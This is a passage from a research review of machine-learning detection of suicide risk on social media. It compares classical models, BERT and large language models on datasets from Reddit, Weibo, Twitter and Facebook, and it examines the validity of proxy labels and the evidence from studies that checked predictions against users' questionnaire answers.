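A word-count model in one paper and a neural network in another may perform differently partly because the papers used different posts and labels. Tests that run both models on the same data avoid this problem, but their results vary a good deal.

In one of the more careful comparisons, Long and colleagues tested the O'Dea and Burnap methods against 28 combinations of network and embedding, plus five pretrained language models, on two data sets. The first had 660 tweets that annotators sorted into three levels of concern. Burnap's rotation forest was competitive with the networks, though some networks with well-chosen embeddings beat it, and BERT did best.

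The second data set had 1,105 Reddit posts, each labeled with its author's risk level. Most of the networks beat both older methods by a wide margin, with accuracies between 45% and 60%, and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did best. But 58% of the posts were labeled "severe risk", so most of the networks did not clearly beat a program that always answered "severe".

Woldegiorgis, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, tested five networks on 5,428 posts in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with few resources for language technology. Annotators had marked 1,987 of the posts as suicidal. The networks were a convolutional network, an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and two hybrids. All five had accuracies between 80.7% and 81.4%, so the more elaborate designs made little difference. A majority vote among the five reached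 83.2% accuracy.

The five designs therefore performed almost equally well on these posts. The study provides less evidence on how older methods compare with newer ones. Woldegiorgis and colleagues also ran logistic regression, a support vector machine and two other classical models, but showed the results only in a chart, without the scores. They tested no transformers, and they trained all their word embeddings from scratch on the Amharic posts they had collected, so the networks did not benefit from large-scale pretraining. They do cite an English study of 232,000 Reddit posts in which a hybrid of a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM reached 95% accuracy, against 91.5% for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

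The ranking of models can also change from one data set to the next. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), BERT scored 98.6% on Reddit posts that expressed suicidal thoughts openly, while a linear support vector machine and XGBoost scored about 91%. On a second data set, whose posts only hinted at such thoughts, the two older methods scored above 99% and BERT scored 93.9%. Hints should be harder for simple methods to detect, so scores above 99% suggest that the two classes in that data set differ in some obvious surface feature, in which case a more sophisticated model has nothing to add.

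Word embeddings do not reliably beat word counts. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) compared them using the same combination of three classifiers. On data sets with equal numbers of threatening and ordinary texts, TF-IDF, which is based on word counts, beat GloVe embeddings and two word2vec-type embeddings. The large language models Llama-2 and Mistral scored highest, but another, Gemma, did worse than BERT.

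### Large language models against smaller ones

Several teams have tested large language models against smaller models on the same posts. Most report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high. With more than two classes, macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size.

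In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested many models on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch that one psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. The table shows their results alongside those of the other teams.

| Study and measure | Smaller model | Large model, prompt only | Large model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanadian and colleagues, 172 Reddit users, F1 | 0.745 and 0.869 | 0.71 to 0.73 | not tested |
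| Qi and colleagues, Weibo posts, F1 for high risk | 0.828 | 0.734 to 0.758 (GPT-4) | 0.785 (GPT-3.5) |
| Feng and colleagues, Reddit posts, four risk levels, weighted F1 | 0.764 | not tested | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Feng and colleagues, same posts, 24 factors, macro F1 | 0.451 | 0.619 to 0.651 | 0.694 to 0.721 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, Reddit posts, four levels, macro F1 | 0.487 (not fine-tuned) | 0.456 to 0.562 | not tested |

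In the two earlier studies, a fine-tuned model from the BERT family scored highest. The ChatGPT scores that Ghanadian and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with one another, so they are only a rough guide. The result from Qi and colleagues is firmer because they repeated each experiment five times and found a statistically significant gap between BERT and the best large model, though their test set had only about 250 posts. On the harder task of sorting posts among twelve kinds of distorted thinking, BERT outperformed prompted models by a wide margin, with an F1 of 0.761 against 0.438 for the best prompt.

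Feng and colleagues tested newer models and found the reverse. Their 1,635 Reddit posts came from only 153 users, and no user appeared in both the training and test data. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, beat a fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa by about six points at classifying risk levels. Even the prompted models beat MentalRoBERTa by 17 points or more at identifying which of 24 risk and protective factors a post mentioned.

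These results probably differ from those of Qi and colleagues for two reasons. Some of the 24 factors had very few positive examples, in one case only eight, which left little for a smaller model to learn from. Feng and colleagues also gave the Qwen models a written definition of every factor, which a large model can use directly, while MentalRoBERTa has to learn each category from examples.

In the comparison by Krishnan and colleagues, the ranking of models depended on the measure. Logistic regression on TF-IDF counts had an accuracy of 56.8%, higher than every prompted model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached 59.1%. GPT-5.5 reached 51.6%. But logistic regression had a macro F1 of only 0.400, lower than all the prompted models, because it never predicted the "ideation" level, which had only 54 posts. Its accuracy came from the two largest classes. Macro F1 is the better guide for a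 service that has to tell passing thoughts from preparation, because a model that cannot recognise ideation is of little use for that task.

The prompted models had an advantage in that test because the psychiatrist who labelled all 516 posts also wrote the definitions and the prompt, so a model that followed the prompt closely was following the labeller's own rules. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and say an independent clinical team should write a second rubric. Asking the best model to reason before answering cut its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435, but the same instruction raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5% on 405 short statements written by a clinician.

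### How much the architecture explains

Cao and colleagues studied 3,652 Weibo users at risk of suicide and 3,677 comparison users. They used each person's 100 most recent ordinary posts and tested their models on 600 people. A support vector machine reached 70.3% accuracy and their full model 91.3%, a gain of 21 points. Their intermediate results make it possible to divide this gain into parts.

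| Change | Accuracy after the change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with LIWC, image and behaviour features | 70.3% | |
| LSTM with word2vec embeddings instead | 79.2% | 8.9 |
| Embeddings with extra training on suicide-related text | 88.0% | 8.8 |
| Two layers of attention, text only | 88.6% | 0.6 |
| Pictures and profile information added | 91.3% | 2.8 |

Replacing the support vector machine with an LSTM added about nine points, though this step also changed the features. Better embeddings added nearly as much with the same network. The elaborate attention design, the paper's main architectural idea, added about half a point on text alone, or three or four people out of 600. The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. With the weakest embeddings, the full model beat the LSTM by 7.3 points, so a better architecture can partly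 make up for poor embeddings.

Some of the gain from the embeddings may also be an artefact. Cao and colleagues trained them on comments from the same online space where they had found their at-risk users. These may have included comments by people in the test set, which would be a form of leakage.

The newest results also show only small gains from larger or newer networks. Feng and colleagues more than doubled the size of their model, from 32 to 72 billion weights, and the weighted F1 for risk levels rose by less than 0.01. Averaging the two models gave 0.840. In *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, Li, Li and Gao (2026) used a newer 27-billion-weight model on the same 1,635 posts and got 0.824, which they raised to 0.837 by taking the answer from the model's internal numbers instead of the word it produced. Their test split was different, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but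 models of three sizes and two generations all scored within about 0.02 of each other.

On matched data, changing the architecture alone has usually raised scores by a few points, and by nine at most in the Weibo study. Pretraining on large amounts of text has often raised them more, and GPUs contributed most through pretraining. These gains are in accuracy or F1, so they cannot simply be subtracted from the rise in AUC from 0.58 to 0.8 or 0.9. One of Feng and colleagues' models had an average AUC of about 0.96 on the 24 factors and a macro F1 of only 0.70, because it ranked posts well but did worse at turning those rankings into yes-or-no decisions, especially for rare factors.

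## How studies decide who counts as suicidal

An accuracy score measures how often a model agrees with the labels in its test set. If the labels are wrong, a model can score well by repeating the errors. A label has construct validity when it measures what the researchers say it measures, in this case whether a person is thinking about suicide, planning it or likely to attempt it. Most social media studies have used proxy labels, which researchers base on online content or behaviour instead of assessing the person.

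### Where the labels come from

Chancellor and De Choudhury recorded how the 75 papers in their review identified people or posts with a mental health problem. The counts add up to more than 75 because many papers used more than one source.

| Source of the label | Papers | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 27 | Had clinicians, researchers or paid online workers read and label the material |
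| Community membership | 25 | Counted people who posted in a forum, followed an account or used a hashtag |
| Self-disclosure | 17 | Searched for people who stated that they had a condition or had attempted suicide |
| Questionnaires | 14 | Gave consenting participants a standard screening test |
| Keywords | 10 | Searched for words linked to a condition |
| Earlier data sets | 9 | Reused labels from published research or competitions |
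| News reports | 2 | Found the accounts of people who had died by suicide |
| Medical codes | 1 | Read diagnoses in health records |

In their review, Di Cara and colleagues found that 17 of the 75 papers used information from outside the platform (questionnaires, news reports or medical codes). The share was slightly higher among suicidality papers. Of the 20 that the review identifies by number, four used questionnaires, two used news reports, and the other 14 relied on what people wrote or did online.

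The later Twitter review by Di Cara and colleagues found a similar pattern. Only 16 of its 119 data sets had outside information. People checked the labels in 54 of the 80 data sets that used keywords or self-disclosure, but the checkers had some background in mental health in only 22.

Many researchers combined sources, for example by searching for keywords and then reading the results. But 33 of the 75 papers accepted their initial proxy without checking it, and Chancellor and De Choudhury found no discussion of which source would give a valid label. Even with questionnaires, researchers have to choose a cut-off. Di Cara and colleagues found Twitter studies that used the same depression scale with a threshold of 22 in one and 30 in another, so a person who scored 25 would be classed as depressed in the first study but not in the second.

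It is also often unclear whether a label applies to a person or a post. In the 2013 to 2018 review, 47 papers classified people, and 25 classified posts and then inferred the writer's state from them. Di Cara and colleagues planned to record this for their Twitter data sets, but gave up because so few papers specified it.

### Choosing people for comparison

A classifier also needs examples of people who are not at risk, and researchers usually found them by a different method from the one they used to find cases. Of the 75 papers, 29 checked that the comparison group did not have the condition, for instance by using people with low questionnaire scores. Another 23 used random users of the platform, and 22 used people who had not disclosed a problem. Only eight matched the comparison users to the cases on traits such as age, gender or activity. Of the 20 papers identifiable as suicidality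 studies, seven used a random sample.

A random sample will include a few people with suicidal thoughts, about 26 in 1,000 going by the Ontario survey of Chan and colleagues. The larger problem is that random users differ from the cases in many ways unrelated to suicide. They may be older, post about sport or rarely write about themselves. As in the worked example of the AUC, a model scores higher when the non-cases are easy to tell from the cases.

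Suicidal and non-suicidal users are easier to tell apart when the comparison group excludes everyone with an interest in mental health. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) compared 500 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch with 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum on Reddit. A model could separate these groups fairly well by recognising people who struggle with their mental health in any way. This design leaves out the hard cases, who are people who post about depression or anxiety but are not suicidal.

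### A difference built in before the test

Badian and colleagues make a more basic criticism of labels that come from the text itself. In a typical study, annotators mark the posts that express suicidal thoughts, and researchers then test whether a model can tell those posts from the others by their language. Researchers normally use a statistical test to check whether the data contradict the assumption that two groups do not differ. Here they already know that the groups differ, because the posts were sorted by language. A high AUC shows that the model has learned the annotators' sorting rule, but not whether the writers were suicidal.

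An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose clinical interviews would find suicidal thoughts in 100 of 1,000 users. Thirty of those 100 write about these thoughts openly. Of the other 900, 20 post something that reads as suicidal but isn't, such as a dark joke or a song lyric. Annotators who see only the posts label 50 users as at risk and 950 as not at risk. Now suppose a model recognises this kind of language perfectly.

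| | Scored against the annotators' labels | Scored against the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 100 |
| People flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 30% |
| Specificity | 100% | 97.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 60% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The model is the same in both columns. Measured against the interviews, it raises 20 false alarms and misses 70 people, but its published score would be perfect because the test labels contain the same 90 errors. In a real study of this kind, the researchers can't find these errors because they have no contact with the people who wrote the posts.

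Badian and colleagues consider the false negatives more worrying, because many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts on social media. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* cites clinical research in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. Concealment could be less common in posts, because people may be more open online than with a clinician.

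The criticism applies most strongly when the model reads the same text that produced the label. Keyword studies can have this problem even without annotators. Di Cara and colleagues note that papers rarely state whether the researchers deleted the search terms from the training text. If a study defines depressed users as those who wrote "depress" five times and leaves the word in the training text, a model can recover the definition by counting the word.

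Coppersmith and colleagues used tweets from before a suicide attempt, and De Choudhury and colleagues predicted who would later post in a suicide forum. Both studies partly avoided the problem, because their models had to find differences that the researchers had not built into the data. The labels are still proxies, since they depend on people choosing to write about suicide in public.

### The Kaggle Reddit data set

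Many researchers have labelled posts by the forum they came from instead of using annotators. The best-known example is a data set of 232,074 Reddit posts on the data-science site Kaggle. According to the description reproduced in Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection*, its creator, Nikhileswar Komati, wanted to build a classifier for suicidal ideation and couldn't find any public data. Komati used Pushshift to collect every post made to r/SuicideWatch from its creation in December 2008 to 2 January 2021, and labelled them all "suicide". The "non-suicide" posts came from r/teenagers, a general forum for young people. An earlier version of the data set also had a separate class for posts from r/depression, which the current one lacks.

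The two classes are almost the same size, and no one had to read the posts to label them. In their comparison of data sets, Zheng and colleagues list this one as having no information about users, so researchers cannot tell which posts came from the same person.

A model trained on this data could classify most of the test posts correctly by learning any of several patterns other than suicide risk. It could learn the vocabulary of school, friends and jokes that is typical of teenagers, and associate its absence with risk. It could learn how people on a support forum explain their situation to strangers and ask for help. It could also learn to recognise distress in general, because the "non-suicide" class contains no forum for people who are unhappy but not suicidal.

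The label is also wrong for some posts. In Zheng and colleagues' data set, 32% of the r/SuicideWatch posts showed no risk to the writer. In the set that Feng and colleagues used, trained annotators put 37% in the lowest category, "indicator". If 32% of the posts labelled "suicide" in the Kaggle set showed no risk to the writer, that would be about 37,000 posts.

A model that recognised risk perfectly would not flag the no-risk posts from r/SuicideWatch, so its sensitivity on the Kaggle labels would be only 68%. Even if it flagged nothing from r/teenagers, its F1 could not be higher than about 0.81. In the main comparison in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, a BERT model trained on the Kaggle set reached an F1 of 0.974 and flagged 97% of the r/SuicideWatch posts. A perfect detector of risk could reach that F1 only if about 5% or less of the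 r/SuicideWatch posts showed no risk. BERT was probably recognising, at least in part, which forum a post came from.

The calculation assumes that the 32% carries over, and it may not, since Zheng and colleagues chose frequent posters from 2020 and 2021. Other evidence suggests that the forum label is more accurate than this. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) describes a set of 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and several other forums. Two coders read a random sample of 756 posts. Hasan and Saquer report Cohen's kappa values of 0.897 and 0.854, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since they give two values for two coders, they probably compared each coder with the existing label, which would mean that the coders nearly always agreed with the forum label.

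The two findings differ mainly because the annotators had different rules. Zheng and colleagues had a separate category for posts that showed no risk to the writer. Hasan and Saquer's coders had to label each post either as open talk of suicidal intent, past attempts or plans, or as public affairs or casual conversation. A desperate post that mentions no intent, attempt or plan fits neither label, and a coder would probably put it with the suicidal posts. Their check is good evidence that r/SuicideWatch posts differ from talk about politics and holidays, but weaker evidence about the writers' risk. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer and LSTM Models for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (2024), an earlier paper on the same posts, used a computer to sort the r/SuicideWatch posts into eight topics and found suicidal words in every topic. However, a topic can contain such words even if many of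 its posts don't.

Large language models offer another check, because they can judge posts without having seen the forum labels. In *Two-Stage Voting*, GPT-5 had an F1 between 0.71 and 0.88 on the Kaggle set, depending on the prompt. When told to judge as an expert, it did not flag 15% of the r/SuicideWatch posts. The paper counts these as misses, though some of the people who wrote them may not have been at risk. GPT-5 certainly made real errors too. When told to be highly sensitive, it also flagged most of the r/teenagers posts, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged 93% of the r/SuicideWatch posts when told to demand strong evidence. People would have to read the disputed posts to tell the model's mistakes from errors in the labels.

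### Other forum-labelled data

Researchers have since built similar datasets. For *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset*, Mafi and Alam (2023) took non-suicidal posts from r/CasualConversation, r/BenignExistence and r/CongratsLikeImFive, forums for small talk, pleasant moments and personal achievements. These posts are at least as easy to distinguish from suicidal ones as posts from r/teenagers are.

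Using other mental health forums for comparison makes the classification task harder but introduces a different problem. According to *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, moderators of forums such as r/depression and r/anxiety remove explicit statements of suicidal intent, which belong on r/SuicideWatch. Moderation therefore causes part of the difference in language between the forums, and a model trained to separate them can learn the moderation rules. Someone with suicidal thoughts who posts on r/depression without stating them explicitly will be labeled "depressed".

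*Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* (2021) treated the forum where a post appeared as an unreliable label. It used 1,895 posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/depression, corrected their labels automatically, and tested the correction method on a separate set of Reddit posts with labels based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Forum labels remain in use. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) starts from 54,412 posts, each labeled with one of five forums.

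Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, merged the Kaggle set with four other public collections to get 262,276 records. They acknowledge that the forum is only a proxy for the condition and list three problems: the data come from people willing to discuss their mental health in public, people can post in a forum without having the condition, and people describe several conditions in the same emotional language. They explain that researchers keep using such labels because privacy, consent and access make it impractical to collect clinically confirmed ones on anything like this scale.

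### Agreement between annotators

Having people read the posts removes the worst errors of forum labels. Researchers usually judge the quality of the annotators' labels by how well the annotators agree.

Shing and colleagues at the University of Maryland built one of the most widely used datasets. *Robin* (2022), a paper on a later dataset, reports that they found 11,129 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch at least once and randomly sampled 934 of them. Annotators rated each person, not each post, as no, low, moderate or severe risk. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.81 among suicide experts and about 0.55 among paid online workers. Alpha works like kappa but treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one. Experts can therefore rate risk from posts fairly consistently. But according to Zheng and colleagues, the dataset's labels come mainly from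 online workers, including in the 621-person version used for a research competition, so models trained on it have mostly learned from the less consistent group.

Person-level labels can also be wrong when researchers apply them to individual posts. Long and colleagues used Reddit posts from 496 of these users, and each post had the risk rating of the user who wrote it, so a harmless post by a person at severe risk was labeled "severe risk." They thought this was one reason their models performed so differently on the Maryland data and on tweets that annotators had rated individually. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) avoids the problem by joining all of a user's posts into one document.

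Long and colleagues' networks scored much lower on the Maryland data than BERT did on the Kaggle set. Some of the gap is because the Maryland task had four classes instead of two. The Maryland users had also all posted in the same forum, so a model could not improve its score by recognising the forum.

For RSD-15K, Zheng and colleagues used three annotators with knowledge of psychology. Each practised on 100 posts until they matched the expert answers at least 95% of the time. All three then labelled the same 4,384 posts, and their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.72. Annotators who picked labels at random, in proportion to how common each of the four risk levels was, would agree on 36% of posts, so a kappa of 0.72 means that two annotators agreed on about 82% on average.

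The remaining 10,229 posts had one annotator each. Experts checked a tenth of each day's work and accepted it if at least 85% was correct. Annotators could set aside posts they were unsure about for a joint decision. This probably improved the labels, but it may also have made agreement look higher than if each person had decided alone.

None of these figures measures construct validity. Three readers can agree that a post looks safe when its writer is in danger, because they see only the text and cannot question the writer. Validity also depends on how the labels are defined. Zheng and colleagues adapted their levels from the C-SSRS, but their top level, "attempt", covers any post that mentions a past attempt, whether or not the person has suicidal thoughts now. A past attempt is relevant to risk, but a model trained on this label learns to detect reported history, which may not reflect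 current suicidal thoughts.

### Testing proxy labels on patients

The most direct test of proxy labels comes from research on schizophrenia. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained three models on three kinds of proxy label that earlier studies had used, all from Twitter:

- The *affiliation* model treated 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation as people with the illness.
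- The *self-report* model used 412 people who had stated on Twitter that they had a diagnosis.
- The *appraised* model used 153 people whose statements two psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets.

Each model also had comparison users with similar numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. A fourth model learned from the posts of patients with clinician-confirmed diagnoses and healthy volunteers screened by clinicians. Of the 88 patients and 55 volunteers, Ernala and colleagues held out 20 patients and 9 volunteers to test all four models. The models were otherwise alike, and used word counts and LIWC categories.

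| Model | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the clinical test | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worst on real patients. Its AUC of 0.20 means it usually ranked the healthy person above the patient. With only 29 people in the test, a model that guessed would often score anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the self-report and appraised models did not do detectably better than guessing. The psychiatrists agreed well on which statements were genuine (a kappa of 0.81), but their labels did not produce a model that worked on patients.

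The errors help explain the failure. Followers of a support organisation include carers, clinicians and campaigners. The affiliation model gave heavy weight to terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "help", and it flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about mental health. The appraised model missed a patient who mostly posted about travel and hobbies.

The test may exaggerate how much of the proxy models' poor performance came from their labels. Those models were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language of the two platforms was similar, and accepted a similarity of 0.84 (on a scale where 1 is identical) for the volunteers. But on a closely related measure, the affiliation data had a similarity of 0.91 to the patients' posts, and the model trained on that data failed badly. The check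 was therefore too coarse to rule out an effect of the platform. The patient model also had an advantage because it was trained on people recruited in the same way as those in the test.

Schizophrenia is also a lasting diagnosis that a clinician can confirm, whereas suicidal thoughts can come and go within days. A label from an old post is therefore probably even less reliable for suicide risk. The closest equivalents to clinical confirmation in suicide research are studies that compare predictions with people's own questionnaire answers.

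### When a proxy label is good enough

A proxy label can be the right one if the task is to sort posts. Di Cara and colleagues note that the choice of outcome implies a purpose, and that sorting tweets into "risky" and "not risky" answers a different question from following a person's symptoms over time. Moderators of a support forum, for example, need to know which posts to read first. They can respond only to what people write, so a label based on a careful reading of the text measures what they need. Researchers have labelled posts on ReachOut, an Australian youth support forum, by how urgently a moderator should reply.

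Badian and colleagues' objection is much weaker for this use, because the moderators want a model that reproduces an expert's reading of each post. A false alarm takes them a few minutes to read, and they would have read the post eventually. The model will still miss people who hide their distress, but the moderators would have missed them without it.

This defence applies much better to labels from human readers than to labels from forums. The Kaggle set gives every r/SuicideWatch post the same label, so the labels don't show which posts are most urgent, and a model that flags 97% of the forum barely helps its moderators. The four-level labels in RSD-15K and the Maryland data are better for finding urgent posts, especially where experts assigned them.

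The defence also doesn't extend to claims about people. Di Cara and colleagues cite an analysis which found that some papers classified single tweets but described the result as classifying users' mental health. A model that sorts a moderator's queue needs no evidence about the writer's state of mind beyond the post, but researchers who want a model to identify suicidal people have to get further evidence from the people or their records.

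## Studies that checked predictions against people's own answers

Some researchers have asked social media users about suicidal thoughts and then tested whether a model could predict their answers from their posts. The answers come from questionnaires rather than the posts, so a model cannot score well by reproducing a reader's impression of the text. These studies are small because each participant has to fill in questionnaires and give researchers access to an account. Most of their AUCs lie between 0.6 and 0.76, well below the highest in the field.

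### Facebook posts

Ophir and colleagues recruited 2,685 adults in the US through Mechanical Turk. They removed 236 people with suspicious internet addresses, 464 who failed attention checks and 335 who had posted nothing on Facebook. Of the remaining 1,650, they kept the 1,002 who had written at least ten posts in the past year, which gave them 83,292 posts. Participants completed eight questionnaires and allowed a one-off download of their posts. Anyone whose answers showed suicidal thoughts received a list of mental health services.

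The labels came from the C-SSRS. The 361 people with at least passive ideation were labeled "general risk", and the 132 of them who also reported something more concrete, such as an intention or a plan, were labeled "high risk".

ELMo, the contextual embedding model, turned each post into a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers then averaged the lists for a person's posts over a year into a single list. This average reflects the general tone of the posts but not their timing, and one desperate week has little effect on it if the rest of the year was ordinary.

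The simpler of their two models, the single-task network, passed this list through several layers to predict suicide risk. Its average AUC was 0.621 for general risk and 0.629 for high risk. This is better than guessing, but perhaps not much better than predicting from age alone. The at-risk participants were 34.6 years old on average and the others 38.3. If ages follow a bell curve in both groups, ranking people from youngest to oldest would give an AUC of about 0.59. At-risk participants also earned about $10,000 a year less. Posts give clues to age and income, so the network may have learned some of these differences instead of signs of suicidal thoughts.

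### How the multi-task network works

The multi-task network received the same list of 1,024 numbers but had to predict eleven other questionnaire scores on the way to suicide risk. It worked in four stages:

1. Five personality traits, including neuroticism and extraversion.
2. Four psychosocial risks: brooding, worry, loneliness and low satisfaction with life.
3. Two psychiatric conditions, depression and anxiety.
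4. Suicide risk.

Each stage passed its output to the next, and every stage after the first also used a shared set of layers that processed the posts directly. During training, the program compared every prediction with the person's actual questionnaire score and adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. During testing, the network received only the posts and estimated everything else.

The average AUC rose to 0.746 for general risk and 0.697 for high risk. Networks with only one of the three groups of extra scores performed worse than the full version. Replacing ELMo with BERT produced a similar pattern, so the gain did not depend on one kind of embedding.

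The extra tasks probably help because a yes-or-no label contains little information. The single-task network had to learn which of 1,024 numbers mattered from only 701 such labels, and a network can easily learn coincidences from so few examples. The eleven scores gave the multi-task network another 7,711 values to learn from. Its shared layers also had to be useful for several predictions at once, and a coincidence that fits one questionnaire is unlikely to fit the others. Ophir and colleagues give this protection against overfitting as a reason for the design.

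The scores are also related to suicidal thoughts. Total scores on the C-SSRS correlated at 0.44 with depression and at 0.35 to 0.38 with anxiety, brooding, worry and loneliness. If a participant is lonely and depressed but has no suicidal thoughts, the single-task network is trained only on the answer "no", which may teach it to ignore real signs of distress in the posts. The multi-task network is also trained on the loneliness and depression scores, which confirm those signs. The depression questionnaire includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead, so its score includes a small part of the outcome.

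The extra tasks improved predictions of high risk less than predictions of general risk. Each training set included only about 92 high-risk people. They were also harder to tell apart from the non-cases, which included the 229 people who had reported milder suicidal thoughts.

The published confidence intervals make these results look more certain than they are. For high risk, the interval for the multi-task AUC is 0.690 to 0.707. But each test set had only about 20 high-risk people, so the AUC from a single test has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13. Using five random divisions of the same 1,002 people reduces that error only partly. The intervals probably reflect how much the average varied between divisions, which is little indication of how the network would do with new people.

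### What the Facebook model responded to

To find out what the network was using, Ophir and colleagues examined the division of the data on which it had scored best for general risk. It had correctly flagged 33 people, about 61% of those at risk in that test set. The researchers searched the 33 people's posts for forms of the words "suicide", "kill" and "die" and found 72 uses. Only one was in a message directly about suicide, and most of the others were figures of speech.

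The words most typical of the correctly flagged people expressed anger, sadness or physical illness, and included "hurt", "cry", "surgery", "hospital" and swear words. The words most typical of people correctly left unflagged were about family, celebrations, gratitude and religion. An annotator looking for suicidal statements would have found almost none in the flagged people's posts, so a study with labels based on the text of posts would have counted most of these people as safe.

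The word lists also suggest that the network may be detecting general distress, and that it can predict suicide risk because the two often occur together. Illness, anger and unhappiness are common in people who are depressed or in pain, most of whom are not suicidal. A detector of general distress would help find people who need support, but would be less useful for telling a suicidal person from a depressed one.

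### Facebook photos

Badian and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used photos from the same pool of 2,685 recruits. They kept 841 people who had each uploaded at least 39 images, 177,220 in total. The outcome was high risk on the C-SSRS, which 92 people (10.9%) had.

Badian and colleagues used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Given a photo and several possible captions, CLIP assigns each caption a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The team wrote 24 plain captions in nine sets. CLIP scored every photo on whether it was bright or dark, whether its feeling was positive or negative, and whether it showed one person, several people, an animal, an object or text. It also scored photos of people on whether they looked happy or sad and whether the photo was a selfie, photos of one person on the person's age group, and photos of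 groups on whether they looked like a family, a couple, friends or colleagues.

For a stock photo of one person, used to illustrate the method, CLIP scored "dark" 0.79 and "bright" 0.21, and "sad person" 0.99 and "happy person" 0.01. The captions about groups counted as zero because they did not apply. The researchers averaged each of the 24 scores over all of a user's photos and used logistic regression to predict high risk from the averages. They trained it on 634 people, tested it on the other 207, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

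| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | 0.623 |
| CLIP's own internal numbers, without captions | 0.696 |
| CLIP's scores for the 24 captions | 0.720 |

All three rows used logistic regression for the final prediction. Switching from ResNet to CLIP produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and the captions added the remaining 0.024. The captions may have helped simply because there were only 24 of them. Image networks usually represent a picture with hundreds of numbers or more, and a training set contained about 70 high-risk people, too few for a regression to set that many weights reliably.

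*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, reports a sensitivity of 52%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 30% for the caption model. The model found about half of the high-risk users, and seven in ten of the people it flagged were not at high risk.

The captions make the predictions easy to inspect. CLIP rated high-risk users' photos as darker and more negative, with more selfies and fewer families. Badian and colleagues interpret this as negative emotion and a weaker sense of belonging, two themes in theories of suicide. Contrary to this interpretation, high-risk users scored higher on photos of friends, and their group photos looked less sad than other people's. The team also tried captions for established risk factors such as drug abuse, but neither CLIP nor the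 researchers could identify these in the photos.

Age is again a possible explanation. The high-risk users were 32.7 years old on average and the rest 37.2, so age alone would give an AUC of about 0.61, nearly the same as ResNet's. Younger people may well post more selfies and fewer family photos whether or not they are suicidal. Comparison with a model that uses only age and income would show how much the photos add.

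The photo model's AUC for high risk (0.720) was slightly higher than the multi-task text model's (0.697). The two samples overlap but are not identical, so the difference does not show that photos are more informative than text. The photo study also does not independently confirm the text study, since both drew on the same group of recruits and their C-SSRS answers.

### SAIPH, a Twitter model

Roy, Nikolitch and colleagues in Ottawa built a model from tweets and later tested it against questionnaire answers. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* (2020) introduced the model as the Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic, or SAIPH. From 2016 to 2019, the team searched Twitter every week for tweets containing "I", "suicide" and either "thinking" or "planning", and downloaded the timelines of the users they found. A program picked out tweets with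 certain word patterns, and a psychiatrist judged whether they expressed suicidal ideation. Most comparison users came from searches for the word "I". Some comparison users had tweeted about suicide prevention or celebrity deaths, which made the comparison harder and more realistic.

Roy and colleagues labeled users based on their tweets, without contacting them. To support these labels, they cite a survey of 1,000 young Japanese Twitter users in which tweeting about suicidal ideation was associated with reporting it. They acknowledge that they could not tell how many comparison users had suicidal thoughts but never tweeted about them.

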